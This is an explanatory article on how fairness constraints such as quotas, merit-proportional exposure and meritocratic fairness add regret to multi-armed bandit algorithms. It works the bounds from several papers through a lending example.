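# The price of fairness in online learning: how much regret fairness constraints add to bandit algorithms

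## What does it mean to say that fairness costs regret?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options whose average payoffs it does not know, and it sees the payoff only of the option it picked. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and researchers call the options arms. The model fits clinical trials, advertising and lending, where each decision yields a payoff and informs the next one. Over the past decade, a growing literature has also required the learner to treat people, or groups of people, fairly while it learns. This usually lowers the learner's total payoff, and researchers call the loss the price of fairness. Its size depends as much on the policy the learner is compared with as on what fairness requires, so two papers that both report a small price may have measured quite different things.

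### A lender who has to learn

Suppose a lender makes one loan per round, choosing among three applicants, one each from groups A, B and C. The lender earns 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise. The repayment rates are 80% for A, 60% for B and 40% for C, but the lender does not know them at the start and sees only whether the people who got loans repay. Each group is an arm, so the number of arms, k, is 3. The number of rounds, T, is the horizon.

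A lender who knew the three rates would lend to A every time and earn 0.8 per round on average. Cumulative regret over T rounds is 0.8 × T minus the learner's expected total earnings. It also equals the sum over the arms of each arm's gap times the expected number of loans to that arm. The gap, written Δ, is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and another one, so each loan to B adds 0.2 to expected regret and each loan to C adds 0.4. A lender who picked among the three arms with equal probability would have an expected regret of 0.2 per round, or 20,000 over 100,000 rounds.

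The difficulty is balancing exploration (trying arms to learn their rewards) against exploitation (picking the arm that looks best so far). A lender who gives each group one loan and then follows the record may see A's borrower default and B's repay, and never lend to A again. If A is the better group, regret then grows in proportion to T. Regret also grows this way if the lender explores too much, for example by picking a group at random in a fixed 5% of rounds. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) points out that such a rule has linear regret, because the lender keeps choosing the worse group in some of those rounds.

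Their own remedy is an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, now the standard one. It gives each arm a score,

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the current round and n is the number of times the learner has picked the arm, and it picks the arm with the highest score. The second term is a margin of error. It is wide for an arm with few trials, which therefore gets another, and each trial narrows it. An arm with a low average and a narrow margin drops out of contention, though never for good, because ln t keeps growing.

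### Regret with no fairness rule

How often does this algorithm pick an inferior arm? Once an arm with gap Δ has had 8 ln T / Δ² trials, its margin of error is at most Δ/2. Barring a freak sample, its average exceeds its true mean by no more than Δ/2 either, so its score is at most its true mean plus Δ, which is exactly the mean of the best arm. The best arm's score lies above that mean, again barring a freak. The inferior arm therefore loses the comparison. Freak samples add fewer than five picks per arm over the whole run, because their probability falls off as 1/t⁴. Multiplying the picks by the gaps gives the bound that Auer and colleagues proved for rewards between 0 and 1:

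regret ≤ Σ 8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ,

with both sums running over the inferior arms. For the lender and 100,000 rounds it comes to 693, against 20,000 for drawing lots. B accounts for about twice as much of it as C, because B is harder to tell apart from A. With a million rounds the bound rises only to 832.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that does well on every problem of the class must, for large T, pick an inferior arm at least about ln T / D times. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arm's rewards and those of the best arm, which measures how much evidence one trial gives that the two arms differ. Wrongly giving up on an arm adds regret proportional to T, so the learner must keep the probability of that mistake down to about 1/T, which takes evidence that adds up to about ln T. For the lender, over 100,000 rounds, the leading term of this bound is about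 110 loans to B and 30 to C, a regret of 34. The UCB guarantee is about twenty times higher but grows at the same rate.

Both results take the gaps as fixed, and the upper bound becomes useless when they are tiny. With two arms 0.001 apart and 100,000 rounds, the formula gives more than 92,000, although a lender who picked the wrong arm every time would lose only 100. The hard problems have intermediate gaps, too small to detect within the horizon but large enough to add substantial regret. The second yardstick, minimax regret, covers these problems. It is the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee on the hardest problem of a class.

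Suppose k arms are identical except for one that is slightly better. In T rounds, a learner can try each arm about T/k times, which is enough to detect only differences larger than roughly √(k/T). If the good arm is better by just that much, the learner misses it much of the time and loses about √(k/T) per round, or √(kT) in total. In *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026) use this classical limit as the baseline for measuring how much regret fairness adds. UCB comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit. To see why, choose a threshold for the gap between an arm and the best arm. Arms with gaps below the threshold together add at most the threshold times T to the regret, and each arm above it adds at most about 8 ln T divided by the threshold. Setting the threshold so that the two groups' totals are equal gives a regret of order √(kT ln T).

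As the number of rounds T rises from 10,000 to a million, ln T grows by half and √T grows tenfold. A fairness rule that adds √T to the regret therefore looks small next to minimax regret, which already grows as √T, and very large next to fixed-gap regret, which grows as ln T.

### Whom the learner can wrong

In the lender's problem, the arms are groups of applicants who want loans. The interests of an applicant from C can conflict with the lender's interest in repayment, and regret measures only the lender's losses. Fairness rules for such problems restrict how often, or with what probability, the learner may pick each arm.

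Groups can also consist of the people for whom an arm is chosen. Suppose the lender accepts everybody and must choose a repayment plan for each borrower without knowing which plans work. The plans are then the arms, the borrowers belong to groups, and a bad plan hurts both borrower and lender. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, distinguish this setting from earlier work in which arms compete for picks. Their main example is warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between patients. Every patient gets some dose, and each needs the right one. They define a group's regret as the reward lost, relative to the best available arm, in the rounds when a member of that group arrives. The group regrets add up to the total, so an algorithm can keep the total as low as possible while one group bears most of it. Fairness in this setting therefore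 concerns how the regret is divided among the groups.

The number of groups, G, also affects regret differently in the two settings. Where groups are arms, another group is another arm, and the unconstrained minimax regret grows as √(GT). Where groups receive the decisions, G and k are separate numbers. If all groups are equally large, the best plan differs from group to group, and data on one group don't help with the next, the learner faces G problems of T/G rounds each. Its worst-case regret is then of order G × √(kT/G), or √(GkT). Going from one group to four doubles this regret even without a fairness rule, because the learner has more to learn, so the increase should not be attributed to fairness.

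### The benchmark decides the answer

Suppose the lender with one loan per round must now give at least 10% of loans to each group. Someone who knew all the repayment rates would give 80% of the loans to A and 10% each to B and C, earning 0.74 per round. This is the fair benchmark, the policy that earns the most among those that obey the rule. The unconstrained benchmark is to lend to A every time, which earns 0.80 per round. The difference of 0.06 is the population-level cost of fairness, which the lender loses every round even when there is nothing left to learn. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same subtraction for problems such as automated lending, where the learner sees each applicant's financial profile before deciding, but it reports regret against the fair benchmark.

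Write V for the reward per round of the unconstrained benchmark and V_fair for that of the fair one. Then

T × V − earnings = T × (V − V_fair) + (T × V_fair − earnings).

The left side is regret against the unconstrained benchmark. The first term on the right is the population-level cost times the horizon, so it grows linearly in T whenever the rule forces the learner away from the best policy, even slightly. The last term, the learning cost, is regret against the fair benchmark, and good algorithms keep it to roughly ln T or √T.

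The table shows the lender's figures for UCB without the quota, then for UCB with the quota, where the lender chooses a group whenever its share falls below 10%.

| Rounds | No quota: regret at most | Quota: population-level cost | Quota: learning cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 555 | 600 | 171 |
| 100,000 | 693 | 6,000 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 832 | 60,000 | 3 |

The lender with the quota has almost no regret against the fair benchmark. The same loans give it a regret of 60,000 over a million rounds against the unconstrained benchmark, about seventy times what UCB guarantees without the quota. Regret against the fair benchmark is small because the quota already forces the lender to explore. After 100,000 rounds, B has received 10,000 loans under the quota, and UCB needs only about 2,300 to tell B from A. The remaining loans to B aren't needed for learning, so the quota works like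 an exploration rate that never falls. *Achieving Fairness in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019) shows more generally that regret is of order ln T against the best policy that meets the quotas, but may be of order T against the best policy without them.

Regret against the fair benchmark is informative only if the learner obeys the fairness rule. If the lender ignored the quota and ran plain UCB for 100,000 rounds, it would earn at least 5,300 more than the fair benchmark, so its regret would be negative. A bound on this regret must therefore be paired with a guarantee that the learner obeys the rule.

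A fairness rule has no population-level cost when the best unconstrained policy already obeys it. For example, a rule against favouring a worse applicant over a better one allows the lender to choose A every time, so it adds regret only while the lender does not yet know who is better. Other rules make the learning harder. In the problem of Xue and colleagues, similar applicants must have similar chances, so the best fair policy depends on how many applicants lie near the approval line and on which side of it. The lender has to learn this as well as the repayment prospects, though it could ignore it without the rule.

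### Where the phrase comes from

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis gave the phrase its standard definition in operations research in 2011, in an article called *The Price of Fairness*. Their problem involves no learning. A planner divides resources among several parties, knows what each would gain from any division, and can either maximise the total gain or follow a criterion of fairness. They defined the price as the fraction of the total that fairness gives up:

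price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair division) / largest possible total.

Suppose two parties share one unit of a resource, and the first gains 3 per unit while the second gains 1. Giving everything to the first party produces the largest total gain, 3. Max-min fairness, which makes the smaller gain as large as possible, gives the first party a quarter and the second three quarters. Each then gains 0.75, for a total of 1.5, which is 50% below the largest total, so the price of fairness is 50%. Proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the gains, splits the unit in half, for a total of 2 and a price of 33%. So even with full knowledge of the gains, the price of fairness for a given problem depends on the fairness criterion.

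For the lender's two benchmarks, the definition gives 0.06/0.80, or 7.5%, at every horizon. Bandit papers have since used the phrase for several other quantities. Akash and Gajane (2026), in *Fairness in two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback*, use it for a difference rather than a ratio. Their learner plays against an opponent and must choose each of its m actions with a probability of at least α/m, where α sets the strictness of the rule. The price is the reduction in guaranteed payoff per round, which is at most α(1 − 1/m). In their smallest example, one action always yields 1 and the other always yields 0, so the guaranteed payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/2. If α is 0.2, the learner loses 0.1 per round, whatever algorithm it uses. They distinguish this price from what they call fair regret, which compares the learner with the best strategy that obeys the rule. They prove a bound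 of order T^(2/3) on fair regret.

Baek and Farias use the same fraction as Bertsimas and his co-authors, along with their bounds on it, but apply it to the regret that groups save by pooling what they learn instead of each learning alone. The price of fairness is the share of this saving that a fair division gives up. If total regret were 100 with separate learning, 60 under the lowest-regret joint policy and 64 under the fair joint policy, the price would be 4/40, or 10%, while total regret would have risen by less than 7%. All these regrets grow only as ln T, so even a high price can mean a small loss of reward per round.

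For Sarkar and colleagues, the price of fairness is a rise in the minimax rate. They treat each round as a person with a claim to a good expected outcome, and a parameter q sets how heavily the worst-treated rounds count. With k arms and T rounds, the smallest regret per round that an algorithm can guarantee rises from order √(k/T) to order √(k^q/T) when q is above 1. The ratio is k^((q−1)/2), up to constants and logarithms, at any horizon. With 16 arms and q = 2, it is 4. However, the larger regret is based on an average that gives extra weight to bad rounds, while the smaller is based on the ordinary average, so a fourfold ratio does not mean that the learner earns less by that factor.

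*Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Russo and Vannella, 2024) measures the price of fairness in trials rather than regret. The learner only has to name the best arm with a given confidence, and each arm must receive a minimum share of the trials. The price is the number of trials needed under this rule divided by the number needed without it. With five arms, four of them equally inferior, the fastest design without the rule spends a third of the trials on the best arm and a sixth on each of the others. The paper's formula for this case implies that reserving 20% for each inferior arm raises the number of trials by 11%. Reserving 24% for each leaves 4% for the best arm and more than triples the number. Learning slows down here because the reserved shares take trials away from the best arm, whereas the lender's quota made learning easier by supplying more trials of B and C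 than the lender needed.

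## What does it cost to guarantee each group a share of the decisions?

The most direct kind of fairness rule, like the lender's 10% quota, guarantees each group a minimum share of the decisions, whatever the learner finds out about the groups. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a platform that must show a housing advertisement to both men and women at least a set fraction of the time. Such a quota may add no regret at first, because a learner needs to try every option anyway. After that, the added regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

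### Keeping the promise in every round

Patil and colleagues guarantee each arm i a share r_i of the picks. After every round t, the arm must have been picked at least r_i × t times, rounded down. The shares must add up to less than 1, and each must be below 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of arms. A tolerance, α, lets an arm fall up to α picks behind this minimum, so α = 0 allows no shortfall. Li, Liu and Ji had earlier guaranteed the shares only on average and in the long run, which allows large shortfalls in the early rounds.

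The method works on top of any bandit algorithm. In each round t, the learner does the following:

1. It calculates each arm's deficit, which is r_i × (t − 1) minus the picks the arm has had so far.
2. If any deficit exceeds α, it picks the arm with the largest deficit.
3. Otherwise it lets the bandit algorithm choose.

The method is called Fair-UCB when its third step uses UCB. Several arms can fall due at once, but the learner can pick only one per round. A waiting arm's deficit grows by less than 1/(k − 1) per round, so it grows by less than one pick even if the learner picks all k − 1 other arms first.

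The guarantee covers an arm's total picks since the start, so an arm can still go a long time with few picks. In one simulation with five arms, each guaranteed a 1% share, the second-best arm got only 9 picks between rounds 5,000 and 15,000. A steady 1% would have given it 100. UCB had picked it so often in the early rounds that it was still ahead of its quota.

### When the quota starts to cost something

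Patil and colleagues first measure regret against the fair benchmark, which picks each inferior arm only as often as the guarantee requires. They call this r-regret:

r-regret = Σ Δ_i × (expected picks of arm i − guaranteed picks of arm i).

The guaranteed number of trials for arm i is r_i × T rounded down, minus α, or zero if that is negative. Fair-UCB's r-regret is at most of order ln T. If every inferior arm has a positive share, r-regret eventually stays below a constant, (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_i, because the quota supplies all the trials that UCB needs. The worst-case r-regret over all gaps is of order √(T ln T), as it is for plain UCB.

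Ordinary regret, against the unconstrained benchmark, also counts the guaranteed picks. Two numbers matter for each inferior arm: the quota requires r_i T − α picks, and UCB may need up to 8 ln T / Δ_i² to tell the arm from the best one. A pick made for the quota is also a trial, so the two don't add up. The arm gets at most the larger number, plus a constant for freak samples, and therefore

regret ≤ Σ Δ_i × max(r_i T − α, 8 ln T / Δ_i²) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δ_i.

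The quota binds for an arm once r_i T − α exceeds 8 ln T / Δ_i². *Achieving Fairness in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, the 2019 version of the same work, gives this condition. The theorem in the 2021 version reverses the inequality. That can't be right, because regret would then stay bounded as T grows, even though the learner has to keep picking inferior arms at a fixed rate. The two cases in the proof have the inequality in the correct direction.

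Suppose the lender has two groups with repayment rates of 80% and 70%, and must give the second group 20% of the loans, with α = 0. The gap between the rates is 0.1, so over T rounds UCB may need to give the second group 800 ln T loans, while the quota requires 0.2 × T. These two numbers are equal when T is about 42,600. The table leaves out the constant, which is less than 1.

| Rounds | Loans the quota requires | Loans UCB may need | Regret at most, no quota | Regret at most, quota |
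|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 7,368 | 737 | 737 |
| 42,600 | 8,520 | 8,528 | 853 | 853 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 9,210 | 921 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 11,052 | 1,105 | 20,000 |

The last figure in the table is both a lower and an upper bound. Any lender who obeys the rule makes at least 200,000 loans to the second group and loses 0.1 on each, so a better algorithm could not reduce the total below that figure. The 42,600 rounds are less certain because they come from UCB's guarantee, which is a loose upper bound. The Lai–Robbins limit for these repayment rates is only about 35 ln T loans to the second group. The quota binds sooner for better algorithms, and for one close to that limit it would start to bind after about 1,300 rounds.

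Raising the tolerance α only delays the extra regret, because α is a fixed number of picks and r_i T keeps growing. To bring the regret after a million rounds back down to UCB's 1,105, the lender would need an α of about 189,000, and the second group would not be guaranteed a single loan during the first 945,000 rounds. In Patil and colleagues' simulations with ten arms and shares of 5%, regret also fell as α rose, but it dropped to a logarithmic level only once α was large enough for the quotas to stop binding.

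A lender who knows T in advance could also make all the guaranteed loans first and learn from them, as the 2019 version proposes. This doesn't reduce the total cost either, since the second group still gets 200,000 loans. It also means the guarantee no longer holds in every round.

### Adding groups

The regret that a quota adds grows differently with the number of groups, G, depending on whether each group gets a fixed share or the groups split a fixed total. Suppose one group is the best and the expected reward from each of the others is lower by Δ. If every group gets a fixed share s, the quota adds s × (G − 1) × Δ of regret per round once it binds, so each new group adds s × Δ. If the groups instead split a fixed total R equally, each gets R/G. The added regret per round is then R × Δ × (G − 1)/G, which stays below R × Δ however many groups there are.

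The next table shows the bounds for a million rounds and a gap of 0.1.

| Groups | No quota | 5% for each group | 20% split among all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,105 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 4,421 | 20,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 9,947 | 45,000 | 18,000 |
| 15 | 15,473 | 70,000 | 18,667 |

Regret rises by 5,000 for every group added when each group is guaranteed 5% of the decisions, but levels off below 20,000 when the groups share a fixed reserve. The gap between the fixed reserve (last column) and UCB without a quota shrinks from about 11,600 with five groups to 3,200 with fifteen, because the learner has to try more groups anyway and the quota picks serve that purpose. Over a longer horizon the gap grows, since UCB's regret hardly increases while the regret added by the quota keeps rising with T. A fixed reserve also guarantees each group less as groups are added, down to 1.3% of the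 decisions with fifteen groups.

When the gaps differ, the regret from a fixed reserve depends on the average gap. A new group that is nearly as good as the best one adds almost no regret, and can even reduce it by taking over part of the reserve from worse groups.

### Groups with many arms

So far each group has been a single arm. In a news feed, a group may contain many articles, and the rule applies to the mix of political leanings, not to individual articles. In *Fair Personalization*, Celis and Vishnoi (2017) let the learner set a probability for every article in each round and draw one at random. The rule sets a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u on the total probability of each group. In their example, Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning articles each have an upper limit of 75%. Every reader then has at least a 25% chance of seeing an article from each side, though the feeds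 can still differ. If ℓ equals u for every group, all types of reader see the same mix. The limits apply to the probabilities in every round, so the number of articles shown from each group meets them only on average, whereas Fair-UCB guarantees the counts themselves.

A quota for a whole group reduces reward less than quotas for each of its members, because the learner can fill the group's quota with its best arm. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, simulated showing a reader articles from two groups of four. The best article had a mean reward of 0.82 in the group the reader preferred and 0.72 in the other. With a minimum share of ℓ for each group, their algorithms earned about ℓ/10 less per round than an unconstrained one, which is ℓ times the difference between the two groups' best articles. A 20% share for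 the less preferred group would reduce reward by 0.02 per round. Giving each of its four articles 5% would reduce it by 0.074, because some of them have much lower mean rewards.

Upper limits can cost far more. If the best article's group may have only a tiny probability, the learner loses nearly the whole advantage of that group in every round. Celis and Vishnoi note that regret against the unconstrained benchmark can therefore be arbitrarily bad, and they prove bounds only on what they call fair regret, measured against the best policy within the limits. Their bound is of order

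k³ ln³ T / γ,

where γ plays the part of the gap. The limits cut out a region of permitted probabilities with flat sides and a finite number of corners, and one of the corners always earns the most. γ is the difference in reward between the best corner and the second best. If the region had curved sides, γ could be zero, and regret could at best be of order √T.

For the lender with three groups and a 10% minimum for each, the corners give 80% of the loans to one group and 10% to each of the others. The best corner earns 0.74 and the second best 0.60, so γ is 0.14. This equals the gap of 0.2 between A and B times the 70% of loans that the quotas leave free. Tighter quotas make γ smaller and the bound larger, but the larger bound is misleading because tighter quotas also leave fewer loans that the lender can misallocate.

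A logarithmic bound can also be too large to be informative. Over a million rounds, the lender's k³ ln³ T / γ comes to about 510,000 before any constant, while even the worst permitted policy would lose only 280,000. The 2018 paper improves on this with two algorithms. The simpler one has fair regret of order k ln T / γ², about 2,100 for the lender before constants. In most rounds it uses the permitted probabilities that look best given the average rewards so far. With a small probability that falls as 1/t, it instead draws from a fixed permitted mix that includes every arm. In both papers the learner treats each type of reader as a separate problem, so the regret bound is multiplied by the number of types.

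### Shares that depend on what the learner finds

A share of picks is easy to guarantee because the learner only has to count. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) studies a rule that guarantees each arm a minimum revenue instead. If the lender owed a group a fixed amount of repayments per round, the group would need a share of loans equal to that amount divided by its repayment rate, which the lender doesn't know. Over T rounds, the lender cannot reliably tell apart two rates that differ by less than about 1/√T. This leaves the right share uncertain by about the same amount, and the error adds up to order √T over all the rounds. The error counts as regret if the group gets too many loans and as a violation if it gets too few. The paper proves a lower bound of order √T on the sum of regret and violation, even on a problem with clear gaps, where the r-regret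 of Fair-UCB would be at most logarithmic.

Rules based on merit raise the same difficulty. Under a plain quota, a group that is almost as good as the best gets no more than one that is much worse, and the best group takes everything that remains. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, require instead that every arm's probability be proportional to its merit:

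probability of arm a = f(μ_a) / Σ f(μ_b),

where μ_a is the arm's mean reward, the sum runs over all arms, and f is a merit function that someone chooses beforehand. The choice of f determines the population-level cost. If merit is simply the repayment rate, the lender's groups A, B and C get 44%, 33% and 22% of the loans. The lender earns 0.644 per round and loses 0.156 against lending only to A, more than twice the 0.06 that the 10% quota costs. With the much steeper function e^(10μ), the shares are 87%, 12% and 2%, and the loss falls to 0.03.

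Only one policy satisfies this rule exactly, and the learner cannot follow it from the start because the arms' mean rewards are unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore track two kinds of regret. Reward regret is how much less reward the learner gets than the fair policy. Fairness regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the absolute differences between the learner's selection probabilities and the fair policy's. Both are necessary because a learner that selects the best arm too often gets more reward than the fair policy, so its reward regret is negative even though it is unfair.

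The FairX-UCB algorithm puts a margin of error around each arm's average reward. From the means within these margins, it picks the set that would earn the most under the merit rule, then draws an arm with the resulting probabilities. Up to logarithms, its reward regret is at most √(kT) and its fairness regret at most L√(kT)/m, where L is the steepest slope of the merit function and m is the smallest merit an arm can have. An earlier method by Liu and colleagues, which also required similar treatment for arms of similar merit in every round, had bounds of order (kT)^(2/3).

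The dependence on L and m is partly unavoidable. Wang and colleagues construct merit functions with a slope of √T, or a smallest merit of 1/√T, for which every algorithm has an expected fairness regret of at least 0.015 × T on some problem. In these cases, a difference in mean reward too small to detect greatly changes the fair shares.

A steep merit function therefore gives up less reward but makes the fair shares harder to learn, though it is less clear how much harder. For e^(10μ), with means between 0 and 1, L/m is about 220,000, and the bound on fairness regret is useless over a million rounds. The bound seems far too pessimistic in simulations with this kind of function, on rewards derived from a dataset of yeast genes, where the fairness regret of FairX-UCB levelled off roughly as the √T rate would suggest.

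### Quotas between groups, merit within them

Group quotas can leave most members of a group with nothing, because the learner fills the quota with the group's best arm. Dividing selections by merit alone gives a small group little in total, however good its members are. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (Pokhriyal, Jain and colleagues, 2024) combines the two rules by fixing each group's share in advance and dividing it among the members by merit. Comparing candidates by their rank within their own group can also lead to equal selection, but it doesn't fix the group shares in advance.

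Their algorithm, BF-UCB, begins by taking the groups in turn until it has tried every arm once. From then on, it first chooses a group and then an arm:

1. If any group is behind its quota, it takes the group with the largest deficit, as Fair-UCB does with arms.
2. Otherwise it takes the group that looks best when each arm counts according to its merit, with an optimistic allowance for error.
3. Within the group, it draws an arm by the method of Wang and colleagues.

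The best group is now the one with the highest merit-weighted average, which need not be the group with the best single arm. Regret against the fair benchmark has two parts, one from picking inferior groups more often than their quotas require and one from using the wrong shares within groups. Pokhriyal and colleagues bound the total regret by order √(nT), where n is the total number of arms. In their simulations, this regret was lower with stricter quotas. With two groups guaranteed 50% each, the first part would be zero because the learner would have no choice of group.

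By contrast, the loss against the unconstrained benchmark grows as constraints are added. In one simulation, a minority group had 10 arms with mean rewards between 0.5 and 0.8, and a majority group had 50 arms with means between 0.7 and 1. Each group had a quota of 40%, and merit was equal to mean reward. Merit shares alone would give the minority group about 13% of the picks, so the quota triples its share. The average rewards in this set-up imply that, once learning is over, the group quotas alone reduce reward by about 9% relative to plain UCB, merit shares alone by about 16%, and the two together by about 22%. Most of this loss comes from the merit rule, which spreads the picks over all the arms in a group instead of using the best one. Pokhriyal and colleagues, however, describe the loss against UCB as not significant.

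### When the learner only has to find the best arm

If the learner stops as soon as it has identified the best arm, a quota requires extra trials, but the total does not keep growing with a horizon. Russo and Vannella show that the price of fairness, defined as the number of trials needed with quotas divided by the number needed without them, has an upper limit. Suppose the quotas reserve a total share R of the trials. The learner can still run the fastest unconstrained design on the remaining 1 − R, so this ratio is at most about 1/(1 − R). For example, reserving 20% of the trials increases the number needed by at most about 25%.

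The number of extra trials the learner actually needs depends on which arms the quotas favour. Russo and Vannella simulated ten arms, with quotas reserving 90% of the trials and a required confidence of 99%. When the quotas roughly followed the fastest design, their algorithm needed 391 trials on average, compared with 436 for a standard algorithm without quotas, a difference within the margin of error. When the quotas favoured the arms that the fastest design tries least, their algorithm needed 1,522 trials, about three and a half times as many as the standard one. The standard algorithm left the worst-treated arm 19 percentage points short of its quota.

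## What does it cost never to favour a worse candidate while still learning?

A quota permanently takes some loans away from the best group. A milder rule only forbids the lender to favour a worse applicant over a better one. Always lending to the best group obeys this rule, so the rule adds regret only while the lender is still learning which group is best. That added regret can be large, and it rises steeply with the number of groups.

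### The rule

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, brought this rule into bandit theory. They call an algorithm δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of arms i and j:

probability of picking i > probability of picking j only if μ_i > μ_j,

where μ_i is the mean reward of arm i. The probabilities are the ones the algorithm uses in that round, given everything it has seen so far. A single breach in a single round makes the whole run a failure, and δ is the permitted chance of such a failure.

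Each arm stands for a population, such as an ethnic group, and each round brings one applicant from every population. Joseph and colleagues nevertheless call the notion individual fairness, because it compares the applicants within a round. A population that is less creditworthy on average may get few loans or none. If the lender knows only each applicant's group, all members of a group have the same expected repayment, so the rule compares the groups' repayment rates.

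Later papers call this meritocratic fairness. The name can be confusing because *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses it for selection in proportion to merit, where even a low-ranked arm must always have some chance of being chosen. The rule of Joseph and colleagues instead lets the lender permanently drop a group once the evidence shows that another is better.

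The rule also never requires favouring a better candidate, so a lender who always drew lots would obey it. In the follow-up paper *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) therefore call it weakly meritocratic and a minimal guarantee. This makes the lower bounds on the regret it adds more informative, because a stricter version of the rule would add at least as much.

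UCB breaks the rule whenever it explores, because it picks one arm with certainty. Each time it tries group B, it gives B a probability of 1 and the better group A a probability of 0. These rounds become a vanishing share of the total, but the follow-up paper points out that the number of people passed over for a worse applicant can still be large. Joseph and colleagues say it is unclear how to allow a small fraction of unfair rounds without permitting discrimination against an equally small population.

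A lender who favoured A from the first round would obey the rule too, but only by luck. An algorithm is δ-fair only if the guarantee holds whatever the true rates are, so it needs evidence before it favours anyone.

### Equal treatment until the evidence is in

The algorithm of Joseph and colleagues, FairBandits, modifies UCB. In each round t it does the following:

1. It puts a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, extending √(ln(π²t²/3δ) / 2n) to either side, where n is the number of trials the arm has had.
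2. It links any two arms whose intervals overlap. Arms that a series of links connects belong to the same chain.
3. It finds the arm whose interval reaches highest, keeps the arms in that arm's chain and drops all others permanently.
4. It picks one of the remaining arms at random, all with equal probability.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence interval contains its arm's true mean in every round. In that case, every arm the algorithm drops is worse than every arm it keeps, and it treats the arms it keeps equally, so it never favours a worse arm.

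The chain causes the algorithm's high regret. If the intervals of A and B overlap, B may be as good as A, so the two need equal probabilities. The same holds for B and C if their intervals overlap. A and C must then also have equal probabilities, even if their intervals are far apart.

Suppose the lender's three groups, A, B and C, have repayment rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, the horizon is 100,000 rounds and δ is about 0.003. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the observed averages match the true rates exactly. After about 760 rounds, A's interval lies entirely above C's, so the lender can be confident that A is better. But B's interval overlaps both until about round 3,500, which keeps the three groups chained together, and C gets about 900 more loans in the meantime. Drawing lots among the three groups loses an average of 0.2 per round, so the lender has lost about 700 by the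 time the chain breaks. From then on it lends only to A. UCB guarantees a regret of at most 693 over the same horizon. With three well-separated groups, a lender that obeys the rule therefore loses about as much as UCB's guarantee allows, though UCB often does better than its guarantee.

### Where the factor of k comes from

With many groups the chain can be long. After t rounds, each of the k arms still in play has had about t/k trials or more, so its interval has a width of order √(k/t), leaving out logarithms. A chain contains at most k intervals, so the worst arm in it can be at most about k widths below the best one. The regret in round t is therefore at most of order

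k × √(k/t) = √(k³/t).

The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T. With the logarithm restored, this gives the bound

regret ≤ order √(k³ T ln(Tk/δ)).

The intervals fail with probability at most δ, and the regret can then be as large as T, so failure adds at most δT to the expected regret. Joseph and colleagues therefore require δ to be below 1/√T, which keeps this addition to at most √T.

Without the rule, minimax regret is of order √(kT), so the rule multiplies it by k but leaves its dependence on the horizon unchanged. The rule also lengthens the wait before learning helps. A lender can lose at most 1 per round, so a regret bound is informative only once it is below T. This happens after about k rounds for √(kT) and about k³ rounds for √(k³T).

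The table gives these quantities for a million rounds, without constants or logarithms.

| Groups | Regret without the rule, √(kT) | Regret with the rule, √(k³T) | Wait without the rule, k | Wait with the rule, k³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,414 | 2,828 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2,236 | 11,180 | 5 | 125 |
| 10 | 3,162 | 31,623 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 4,472 | 89,443 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

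With a hundred groups, a million rounds are too few for the bound to promise anything at all.

### Why no fair algorithm avoids the wait

FairBandits is so cautious that it can keep lending to a group that is plainly worse than the best. Joseph and colleagues prove that fairness makes this caution unavoidable on some problems, where every fair algorithm loses a constant amount per round for at least order k³ ln(1/δ) rounds.

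The hard problem has k arms whose possible means are spaced 1/(3k) apart, which is about 3.3 percentage points with ten arms. A separate coin toss for each arm i decides whether its mean is 1/3 + i/(3k) or one step higher. Arms i and i + 1 have equal means if arm i gets its higher value and arm i + 1 gets its lower one, which happens with probability 1/4.

A fair learner must not favour either of two equal arms. As long as the data leave a chance of more than δ that two neighbouring arms on the ladder are equal, treating them differently carries too high a risk of breaking this rule. This applies to every pair of neighbours, so the learner must choose all k arms with the same probability.

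To stop treating all k arms equally, the learner must find out which of its two possible values some arm has. The values differ by 1/(3k), and the error of an average over n trials is of order 1/√n, so the arm needs at least order k² ln(1/δ) trials. Until then each arm gets only one round in k, so the learner must wait for order k³ ln(1/δ) rounds. During that time it earns about 1/2 per round, while the best arm yields at least 2/3.

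The loss in this example comes entirely from the ban on favouring an arm without proof that it is better. A learner that knew how the ladder was built would know that no arm is better than the top one, and without the rule could pick it from the first round. The rule prevents this because the second arm might be as good as the top one, the third might be as good as the second, and so on to the bottom.

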